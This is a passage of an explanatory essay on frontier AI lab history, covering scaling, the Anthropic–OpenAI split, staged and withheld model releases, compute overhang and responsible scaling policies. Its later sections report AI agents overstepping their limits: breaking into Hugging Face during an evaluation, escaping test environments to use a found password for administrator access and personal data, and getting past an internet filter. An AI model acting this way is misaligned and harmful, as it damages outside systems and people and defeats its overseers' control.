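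Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo there. It argued for scaling up language models and for the "pure language hypothesis", the idea that a system could become generally intelligent by learning from language alone. At least one rival therefore heard the case for scaling months before GPT-3. But Irving had brought the memo with him from OpenAI, so the idea had spread from there rather than arising independently at a second lab. Hao also reports that it took GPT-3 to convince DeepMind to put more resources into language models.

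Her conclusion that companies outside OpenAI moved only after ChatGPT is right about very large investments but not about training large models. In the introduction to the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues list earlier language models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, which came from Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The largest appeared a year after GPT-2 and was about 11 times its size. At that pace, another company would have had a model as large as GPT-3 by early 2021, less than a year after OpenAI. DeepMind, Google, and Microsoft with Nvidia all trained models larger than GPT-3 before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

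That extrapolation probably makes OpenAI's argument look stronger than it is. GPT-2 had itself encouraged other companies to build larger models, and each further step cost much more than the one before. One critic from the AI safety movement guesses that OpenAI brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years. The plausible range is several months to several years, and it is hard to narrow because the people who trained every later model had seen GPT-3's results.

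By 2026 several companies were training frontier models, which made the argument much harder to dismiss. Anthropic still relies on it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus for the company's stock market listing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, because a slowdown would have to cover the whole industry. That may be correct today because of competition between companies, but the founders' own work at OpenAI helped create that competition.

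### Did a lead buy time?

Amodei planned to scale quickly and release slowly so that OpenAI would have the most capable model for a time and could work on making it safe. This could succeed only if rivals learned little from OpenAI, the company held the model back, and its researchers used the time well.

OpenAI gave away much of its lead through publication. In January 2020 Kaplan, Amodei and their colleagues published the scaling laws, which any competitor could use to estimate roughly how much a model would improve with more compute. The GPT-3 paper then described how to build the model and what it could do. Critics ask why people who wanted to avoid a race would publish such work. OpenAI's researchers belonged to an academic community that expected them to share results, but a lab that did so could hardly count on a long head start.

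Amodei also did not control the release. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, with restrictions, and Amodei told Big Technology that such decisions "are not things that you control just by training the models". Hao reports that Amodei and others complained to individual board members about Altman. They believed Altman had settled the terms of GPT-3's deployment and the Microsoft deal in advance, while letting those who disagreed think they still had a say.

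OpenAI did use its lead to apply human feedback to GPT-3, as Amodei had hoped. The resulting model, InstructGPT, followed instructions better and was much easier to sell. Any company with a chatbot would have had commercial reasons to do similar work, so it is unclear how much extra safety the lead produced.

The plan failed at OpenAI mostly because the long delay before release never happened. That failure is stronger evidence about who made decisions at the company than about whether a lead can be useful. Anthropic later adopted a stricter version of the plan. It wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally did not publish research that improves capabilities, to avoid speeding up the field, and that it had kept its first Claude model for safety research before deploying it.

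### Using up the overhang

Another argument, common at OpenAI in its early days, was that waiting could itself be dangerous. If labs stopped scaling while computers kept improving, unused computing power would build up, known as a compute overhang or hardware overhang. Someone could later use all of it to train a single model, and society would face a sudden jump in AI ability instead of a series of smaller ones.

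The size of the jump depends on how fast computing power grows while the labs wait. Suppose they stop for five years and then use everything available. These are the results for three invented growth rates, with Kaplan and colleagues' formula relating loss to compute:

| Growth in available compute | Jump after five years | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 1,024 times | 29% |
| 2 times a year | 32 times | 16% |
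| 1.4 times a year | 5.4 times | 8% |

If labs never stopped, the loss would instead fall by about 7% a year at the fastest rate, and people could adjust to each new model.

But the growth rate depends partly on what the labs do. Microsoft built more data centres to serve OpenAI, and Nvidia expanded production as demand rose. Without those orders, growth would have been nearer the bottom of the table than the top. Scaling now uses up some of the overhang, but it also funds the chips that make the next jump possible.

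An overhang did exist in 2019, because a lab willing to spend more could use thousands of existing chips where others used dozens. GPT-3 used up this overhang in one step, with about 300 times GPT-2's compute. If the aim was to avoid sudden jumps, the colleagues who wanted smaller steps had the better plan.

Christiano, the first inventor of learning from human feedback, later judged that the overhang effect had been real. He guessed that it outweighed all the additional direct work the safety community would have done if AI progress had been slower five years earlier. His comparison leaves out the extra time that slower progress would have given governments and the public. In 2023 he wrote that the risk from rapid AI development was very large, and that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause would reduce it if it also covered hardware. Such a pause would avoid most of the overhang, because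 the supply of chips would stop growing too.

Altman made the overhang part of OpenAI's public reasoning in his essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). He wrote that AGI could arrive soon or late, and that the takeoff, the change from early AGI to far more powerful systems, could be slow or fast. He said many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff, partly because an early start would leave less of an overhang.

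His later conduct fits this reasoning poorly. When chips became scarce, he asked investors in the United Arab Emirates to fund a huge expansion of chip manufacturing. A chip shortage would have slowed the takeoff, the outcome he had called safest. He could reply that chips in constant use create no overhang. They would still allow faster progress, though, and in his essay he valued a slow takeoff because it would give people time to solve safety problems.

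### Does safety research need frontier models?

The argument that has lasted best is that researchers cannot learn to control powerful systems without having them. Amodei's main example is debate, a method he and others proposed at OpenAI in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, a person judges which made the better case, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a person can judge arguments about a question they could not answer alone. When researchers tried it, the models of the time argued too incoherently for anyone to judge. Amodei told Patel that thinking of such a method is a very small part of the work, and that researchers learn mostly from seeing it fail in practice.

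A less obvious case he gave was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. He conceded that it might be the one area where researchers had made a lot of progress without frontier models. But OpenAI had recently used a strong model to explain parts of a weaker one, and Anthropic had found the same approach useful. *Core Views* similarly describes Anthropic's capabilities work as the source of the models the company uses in alignment research.

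Later events support part of this argument. Nobody could have used GPT-2 to study how agents coordinate an attack like the one on Hugging Face, or how a model behaves when it suspects a test. But several of the best experiments on filtering used models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Part of frontier research also addresses problems that exist only because labs built frontier models.

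The argument also moves rather quickly from needing a capable model to needing one of the most capable in the world. A lab one generation behind could have run debates between coherent models, only later. Amodei considered this in 2023, when Patel asked how Anthropic would keep up once a training run cost $10 billion. Anthropic could leave the frontier and work with weaker models, but he doubted that it would learn enough, or learn it fast enough. Or it could find the money and accept the trade-offs, hoping to push competitors to copy its safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He also hoped that growing danger would lead companies or governments to slow scaling, which would spare Anthropic the choice.

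Anthropic has mostly chosen to find the money. According to a Reuters analysis published in The Straits Times, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* (2026), the same argument is central to the company's prospectus. Anthropic tells investors that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, and also warns them that more powerful AI is more likely to act in unexpected or dangerous ways. Both claims can be true, in which case the argument for staying at the frontier depends on safety research gaining more from each new model than the model adds in risk. Nobody has a reliable way to measure either the gain or the added risk.

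### The founding of Anthropic

In December 2020 Amodei left OpenAI with his sister Daniela, policy director Jack Clark, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and several others. They founded Anthropic early the next year. The founders included Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper, and Kaplan, first author on the scaling-law paper.

At a public event in 2025, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Dario Amodei said that OpenAI's leaders had broadly accepted the scaling hypothesis. His group had measured scaling trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and expected them to continue in models that cost billions. The group concluded that such a technology needed great care, both in making the models predictable and in deciding who used them and how, but did not feel that the leadership took this seriously. He declined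 to give the reasons in detail.

Amodei told Big Technology that a company's leaders have to be honest and sincere in their motives, or "you're just contributing to something bad". Clark recalled that the group spent half its time trying to persuade colleagues of its views. In Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have* (2026), Amodei explains that he saw no point in arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust.

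Hao accepts that the two sides disagreed about safety but thinks the split was also about power. In her account, Amodei wanted to develop AI according to his own values and to get away from Altman. The group was also in a hurry, and one of those who left told her, "We're on a clock." The scaling laws implied that training a leading model would keep getting more expensive, so anyone who wanted to start a competitor had to do it soon.

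A 2026 Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima, also describes years of quarrels over credit and authority. When Brockman asked to join the language project, Dario Amodei opposed it, and Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than accept him. Altman later accused the Amodeis of plotting against him, which they denied. When Altman tried to persuade Dario Amodei to stay in 2020, Amodei said that he would have to report directly to the board if he stayed, and that he could not work with Brockman.

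In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Big Technology that AI should benefit everyone, "not just those who say it's too risky for anyone but themselves". The spokesperson added that OpenAI's decisions on partnerships and releases had since become standard across the industry, including at Anthropic.

These accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact. A person who thinks a technology could be catastrophic, and who distrusts the head of the company building it, has a safety reason to want control. Someone who simply wants control could give the same reason, so the founders' motives are a poor guide to whether the split made AI safer, and their later conduct is more useful evidence.

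In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting two kinds of company. One tries to improve the world by selling products, and the other works for the public good, for example by studying AI's dangers. He thought the ideal was a mix of 75% public good and 25% market. Some of Anthropic's decisions fit that ideal. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic paid for interpretability research for about four years with no commercial return, and that it held back the first Claude for roughly six months.

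Commercial motives soon played a larger part. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained a summary of Anthropic's pitch to investors, which proposed spending a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. The model would need about 10²⁵ FLOP, some 30 times GPT-3's compute. Hao concludes that Anthropic came to differ from OpenAI in style but not in substance. This is fair about scaling but gives too little weight to the delay and the research. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reports that Amodei admits the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

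By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Its core business plan was to have AI systems improve their own successors, and it told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

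## Holding back a finished model

Amodei's plan to scale quickly and release slowly assumed that a lab could keep a finished model from the public while its researchers worked on the dangers. OpenAI had already tried something like this with GPT-2 in 2019. Over the next three years OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic each held back language models in other ways, until ChatGPT put labs that waited at a much greater disadvantage.

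### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. On 14 February 2019 it published a paper about the model and released the smallest version, but withheld the three larger ones, the training code and the corpus. OpenAI called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and promised to discuss the policy again in six months.

The fear was automated fake news, impersonation and abuse. In its August report, as quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI reasoned that larger models write more coherently and so could do more harm. By releasing the sizes one at a time, it could use what it learned from each to decide about the next. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI wanted time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and to give society time to adapt.

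| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples from the larger models and a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a standard contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and a description of the model's biases |

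Between releases, OpenAI let four research groups study the full model. Kreps and McCain's group at Cornell found that readers considered GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and showed it could produce propaganda for each ideology. A group at the University of Oregon built tests for bias, and one at the University of Texas studied whether detectors could still identify GPT-2's output after fine-tuning.

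Detectors of machine-written text often didn't work well enough. In August OpenAI wrote that a useful detector would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, while existing ones reached the low to mid 90s. At that lower accuracy, most of the posts a detector flags can be written by people. Suppose that machines wrote 1% of a million posts, and that a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of text. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 that people wrote, so only 16% of the posts it flags are machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, 91% would be.

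OpenAI wrote that the findings on credibility made it more cautious about releasing language models, in the same post that released the 774-million-parameter version.

### The copies

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several labs also chose to wait. Hugging Face decided not to release a large version of a chatbot it had built on GPT-2. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI kept back the larger versions of Grover, a similar model that wrote news stories. AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and pointed out that this matched what others had already released.

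This restraint was voluntary, so any one group could end it by publishing its own model. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They were recent graduates of Brown University and had used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model. For more than two months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, anyone could download a model of that size from someone else.

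OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, because it wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. When it published the full model in November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that determined attackers could build a copy without its help. It also cited a second Cornell survey, in which readers rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of ten, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model's. This small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model.

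That comparison is a weak argument for release. It measures the full model against one OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier, and a lab that always compares a new model with its last release can reach almost any level of danger in small steps. The copies were a better reason, because by November withholding the original would mostly have hindered researchers who wanted to study it.

### Stunt, rehearsal or false alarm

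Many AI researchers thought at the time that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some called its decision to withhold the model a publicity stunt. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that OpenAI let selected news outlets try a demonstration of the model but did not give the model to other researchers. OpenAI also had reasons to want attention, since it set up a profit-making arm in March and received $1 billion from Microsoft in July. Critics added that secrecy hurt scientists who could not afford to replicate the work.

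The announcement brought OpenAI a great deal of publicity, but the company could have wanted the attention and also believed its warning. Over the next nine months, it recruited outside groups, published results that made its own detector look inadequate, and then released the model without any dramatic finding to justify the wait. A company interested only in headlines had no need to do this.

The online magazine The Gradient published an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model, and then a reply. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* rejects the comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. It also argues that AI research is sustainable only if researchers consider how others might misuse what they release. OpenAI made this second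 argument too, and it doesn't depend on whether GPT-2 was dangerous. The company expected the problems to grow with later models and wanted the field to practise on an easy case.

The release had mixed results as practice. OpenAI learned how to share an unreleased model under contract and how hard it was to coordinate with competitors, who were reluctant to discuss their own systems and often had no obvious contact person. But OpenAI chose the partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral board should decide who gets early access, since testers who depend on the developer for access may worry about losing it if they publish unflattering results.

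Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI during the release, looked back on it in a 2024 essay, which Willison (2024) quotes at length in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark compares forecasters of AI risk to traders who correctly predict a price but go bankrupt before the market reaches it. He thinks that harms predicted from a good understanding of the technology will happen eventually, but that the people who predict them have a poor record of guessing when, on what scale and how severely. He sees this as a serious problem when people use imagined future harms to justify present policy.

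The influence campaigns that OpenAI reported in 2024 support Clark, since they came five years after its warning and seem to have had little effect. He also warns that governments rarely give back powers they have acquired. In a passage quoted in *GPT2 five years on*, he prefers a few policies that would be good in any future to a confident bet on one particular future. He still supports OpenAI's original GPT-2 recommendation that governments monitor what AI can do and how it spreads.

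His warning applies less well to GPT-2. A company can end a delay whenever it likes, and OpenAI ended this one within nine months, so the delay did little harm even if it was a mistake.

OpenAI returned to the argument in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It says it used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden leap, which meant practising for that moment by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It gives the initial decision not to release GPT-2 as the example. OpenAI now expects steady progress and prefers iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, watching how people use them and improving the next ones.

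Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped plan the GPT-2 release, publicly objected to the new account. He wrote that none of the caution over GPT-2 came from a belief in sudden progress, and that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, which made it an early case of iterative deployment. He warned that if the company came to treat past concern as alarmism, its staff would need overwhelming evidence of imminent harm before they could act, and would otherwise "just keep shipping".

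Brundage was defending his own work, but the documents from 2019 support him. OpenAI said it withheld the model because people might misuse it, and it aimed to learn from small models before releasing large ones. The company's wording has also changed. In the version Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI called the caution "disproportionate" and left out the word "initially", which made it easier to forget that it did release the model. Mowshowitz accepts that withholding GPT-2 was a mistake, but he thinks people who remember only that OpenAI looked silly, without working out why, will respond too late to a real danger.

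### GPT-3 behind an interface

OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with GPT-3. Four later cases each withheld something different:

| Model | What the lab withheld | How long | Who decided | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Parameters, and at first open sign-up | Sign-up: June 2020 to November 2021; parameters: no end date | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI dropped the waiting list once it had more safeguards |
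| Meena and LaMDA (Google) | Public use of the chatbots | January 2020 to March 2023 | Google executives | Competition from ChatGPT |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | The model's existence and results | December 2020 to December 2021 | DeepMind | Publication with a paper on risks |
| First Claude (Anthropic) | Public use of the model | Spring 2022 to March 2023 | Anthropic's leaders | Other companies' models had nearly caught up |

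In June 2020, two weeks after the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI opened a programming interface. Developers could send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's continuation, but they did not get the parameters. OpenAI's commercial reasons were that customers would pay for each use and that few companies could run such a large model themselves. It also argued that an interface was safer than publishing the model because OpenAI could restrict access if people found a harmful use.

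In 2021, OpenAI discovered that some players of AI Dungeon, a text game built on GPT-3, were using it to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI told the game's developer to stop them, and the developer added a clumsy filter that angered many players. OpenAI could insist on the filter because it could have cut off the game's access to GPT-3, whereas nobody could have cut off a game running on a downloaded copy of GPT-2.

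A company that offers a model through an interface controls only its own copy. In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, which got access to the model itself. Others built similar models using the design in OpenAI's paper. In May 2022 Meta offered researchers a model with 175 billion parameters, and two months later a large group of volunteers and academics released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that almost anyone could download. GPT-3's restrictions therefore held for about two years, four times as long as GPT-2's. They held longer because GPT-3 was far more expensive to reproduce. Secrecy wasn't the reason, since OpenAI had described both models in detail.

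### Google's chatbots

Google had a capable chatbot nearly three years before ChatGPT. In January 2020 it described Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, and said it was not offering a public demonstration because such a system was difficult to make safe and unbiased. It said it might release the parameters within months but did not.

Two of Meena's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to release it to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google executives turned them down several times, saying the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Their team then built LaMDA, which eventually had 137 billion parameters. Google showed it on stage in May 2021 but did not let anyone outside the company try it. In August 2022 Google began giving small groups of Americans access to an app in which LaMDA could perform a few narrow tasks,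 such as suggesting steps towards a goal.

Google's reasons for holding back its chatbot were probably mixed. In December 2022 Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean told staff that Google risked more than a start-up by giving wrong answers, because so many people rely on it for correct ones. A chatbot also threatened search advertising, which brought in most of the company's revenue. A cautious executive and one protecting only revenue would both have held the chatbot back, so the decision alone is weak evidence that Google cared more about safety than OpenAI did.

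Keeping LaMDA internal also made it hard for outsiders to check claims about it. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that LaMDA was sentient. Google disagreed and later fired him for breaking confidentiality rules, but outsiders had only his edited transcripts and the company's statements to judge by. De Freitas and Shazeer, who disagreed with Google's decision to hold LaMDA back, had by then left to found Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022.

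### Gopher and the first Claude

DeepMind trained Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model, over 38 days in November and December 2020. It announced the model a year later, on 8 December 2021, with a long study of the risks of language models. The study, led by Laura Weidinger, describes 21 risks in six groups, from discrimination and leaks of private information to fraud and job losses.

DeepMind never offered Gopher to the public. More unusually, competitors didn't know for a year that it existed, so they could not react to it. It is hard to say how much of that year was restraint, because the paper on Gopher has dozens of authors and reports results on 152 tasks, and writing it would have taken months in any case. The delay also kept less from competitors than DeepMind might have expected when training ended. By December 2021, AI21 Labs had released a model slightly larger than GPT-3, and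 Microsoft and Nvidia had announced one nearly twice the size of Gopher.

Anthropic explained its own delay more clearly. *Core Views on AI Safety* dates the first Claude's training to spring 2022. Anthropic wanted to use the model for safety research, and it worried that demonstrating advanced abilities could speed up other labs even if it published no technical details. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei has put the delay at about six months, but Anthropic's dates make it closer to a year. He may have been counting only the time before some partner companies got access.

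If a lab holds back a model because it is ahead of what the public has seen, that reason lasts only until a competitor releases something similar, whether or not anyone has solved the safety problems. Under this policy, Anthropic would have had to let its competitors decide when it released Claude, or give up on selling it.

### ChatGPT and the cost of waiting

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its model, from the GPT-3.5 series, was similar to one that developers had been able to use for months. OpenAI trained it for conversation and offered it through a free chat window, and about a million people signed up in five days.

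Anthropic's secrecy seems to have contributed to the timing of ChatGPT's release. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders rushed it out in about two weeks after hearing rumours that Anthropic was preparing a chatbot. Anthropic had held back its model to avoid speeding up its competitors, but if the report is right, OpenAI sped up anyway because it could only guess when the model would appear.

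OpenAI's board apparently did not know about the launch of ChatGPT in advance, so it could not have delayed it, whatever its formal powers. Shivon Zilis, a board member at the time, testified in 2026 in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI becoming a profit-making business. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her saying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness. But Helen Toner, another former director, had said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT from Twitter.

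Google's management declared a "code red" in December, according to the New York Times, and Pichai moved teams onto new AI products. The newspaper reported in January 2023 that an internal presentation proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept and to speed up its reviews of whether products were fair and ethical. On 6 February Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on a small version of LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

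Google opened Bard to the public in Britain and the United States on 21 March. Bloomberg later reported that employees who tested it called it a "pathological liar", and that the head of the team reviewing its risks had overruled colleagues who thought it wasn't ready. She replied that the decision wasn't hers alone and that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

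LaMDA had not become much safer between November and February. Google lost little by waiting before ChatGPT, since few people knew a chatbot could be so popular, but afterwards it risked losing users, staff and investors' confidence with each month of delay. Every lab with a finished model, including Anthropic, faced the same change. OpenAI later called ChatGPT a Rorschach test, because people who expected sudden progress saw its release as harmful and those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn. On either view, the release had a harmful effect on other companies' safety reviews.

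### GPT-4's seven months

OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5, in August 2022 but held it back until 14 March 2023. During that time, more than 50 outside experts tested it for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI trained it further on what they found. By OpenAI's own measurements, the released version was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests that broke the company's rules.

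OpenAI also asked forecasters how releasing GPT-4 might speed up the race between labs. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would reduce that risk. OpenAI noted that, in its recent experience, quiet announcements had limited effect. The obvious example was ChatGPT, which it had introduced as a modest research preview.

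The public was able to use GPT-4 before its release in March. Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February and later confirmed that it ran on GPT-4. Within days the chatbot had insulted users and declared its love for a journalist, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified in the Musk case that Microsoft had earlier deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. The two companies had set up the board to approve releases. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not consider the model a huge risk, but wanted OpenAI "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". When the New York Times first reported the tests in 2024, Microsoft denied that they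 had involved OpenAI's models, then acknowledged that some had used an early version of GPT-4. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that, in a separate case, Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). This was incorrect, and when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. Murati has since founded a competing company, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023. Both accounts show that the months of testing protected the public only if OpenAI's partner and its own chief executive respected the board, though they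 concern a few cases and do not show that OpenAI routinely avoided its reviews.

### Once the method is public

Each of these delays gave a lab temporary control over its own model but not over anyone else's, and the cost of making a copy falls quickly. Gokaslan and Cohen needed about $50,000 of computing to replicate GPT-2 in 2019. In July 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced the full GPT-2 for about $670. A month earlier, Willison had written that a GPT-2-class model cost around $20, though on Karpathy's figures that was the cost of the smallest size. If a lab withholds a model today, how long competitors take to match it therefore depends on their budgets and on how much the lab has published.

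Leaks can shorten that time further. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own computers and planned to publish the parameters later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but it was on public file-sharing networks about a week after its announcement in February 2023. Serious research into a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

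A delay is still useful when the lab has specific work to do during it. OpenAI changed GPT-4's behaviour during its seven months of testing, and because it kept the parameters private, it could continue to do so after release. A developer that publishes a model's parameters permanently loses that ability, so a short wait is more useful before publication than before opening an interface. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Nolan that learning from releases works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. A lab whose next model may be very different has more reason to test it before outsiders can use it.

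Holding a model back from customers does not prevent harm it causes while the lab itself is running it. That mattered little for GPT-2, which could only write text. By July 2026 OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and not selling them would not have stopped the attack. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra that September, but this does not prevent harm from the model for as long as the company's own staff continue to run it.

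## Deciding whether a pretraining run may start

To prevent harm during its own tests, a lab has to act before it has a finished model to release. OpenAI learned this from the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic had smaller failures of the same kind. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, that four of its models had got out of their testing environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes one case. An early version of a model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, where it changed settings and reached someone's personal data. The test should have run offline, but an error had left it connected to the internet.

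Someone could also steal an unreleased model by copying its parameters, often called weights. At two bytes each, Beam's parameters would fill about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A thief could run the copy, remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, and pass it on, and the developer could not recall it.

Labs also use new models to build the next ones. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A flaw in one model could therefore affect its successor before anyone outside the company had seen either.

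Pretraining is fairly safe, because the network only predicts text and has no tools to act with. The danger comes from having the trained model afterwards. Before the run starts, a lab can strengthen its security while there is no model to steal, and it can change the corpus without discarding an expensive run.

### Thresholds in Anthropic's 2023 policy

Anthropic set rules for this decision in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels for dangerous pathogens, and put Anthropic's models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed early signs of being able to act on its own. Anthropic could keep training a level 3 model only if its security made theft of the model unlikely for criminals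 and very expensive for a government. Releasing the model required further safeguards.

Anthropic promised to test for these abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), even in the middle of a run. It aimed to design tests that gave a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the threshold. For example, if a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP shows no warning signs, the threshold should lie above 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the next test, at 4 × 10²⁵, comes before the model can reach it. If a test gave a warning and the security was not ready, Anthropic had to pause training until it was.

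This margin protects a lab only if dangerous abilities grow fairly steadily, but an ability can improve sharply from one model to the next, as arithmetic did with GPT-3. The tests were also hard to interpret. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its level 3 protections as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for biological weapons.

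Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead committed to publishing safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports.

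Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that its tests were ambiguous and that one company could hardly meet the security requirements at the higher levels alone. The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it allowed for an exception only in an extreme emergency. By 2026, keeping the promise had become much more likely to hurt the company. By removing it, Anthropic gave up the one rule that could have forced it to stop a run against its commercial interests.

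### OpenAI's pauses

The pauses of 2026 came from decisions that the companies made one at a time, mostly after something had gone wrong:

| Lab | Announced | What it stopped or postponed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
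| Anthropic | 31 August | Outside cyber tests and riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | By 25 September | Work with tools on its most capable models | Until it is confident in added safeguards |
| Anthropic | 26 October and 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | Until January at the earliest |

During its August pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Pretraining researchers also worked on safeguards and security, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that these slowdowns were a good first step but that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. He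 wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

News reports disagree about the reason for OpenAI's September pause. Press Trust of India traces it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press links it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said the pause covered "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use", and many reports took this to mean that it had stopped all training of its latest models. If "with tool-use" also applies to "training", ordinary pretraining, which involves no tools, could have continued.

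A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI kept the base model. Keeping it makes sense if the fault came mainly from post-training, but the company still has to protect it from theft.

### The case for a safety case

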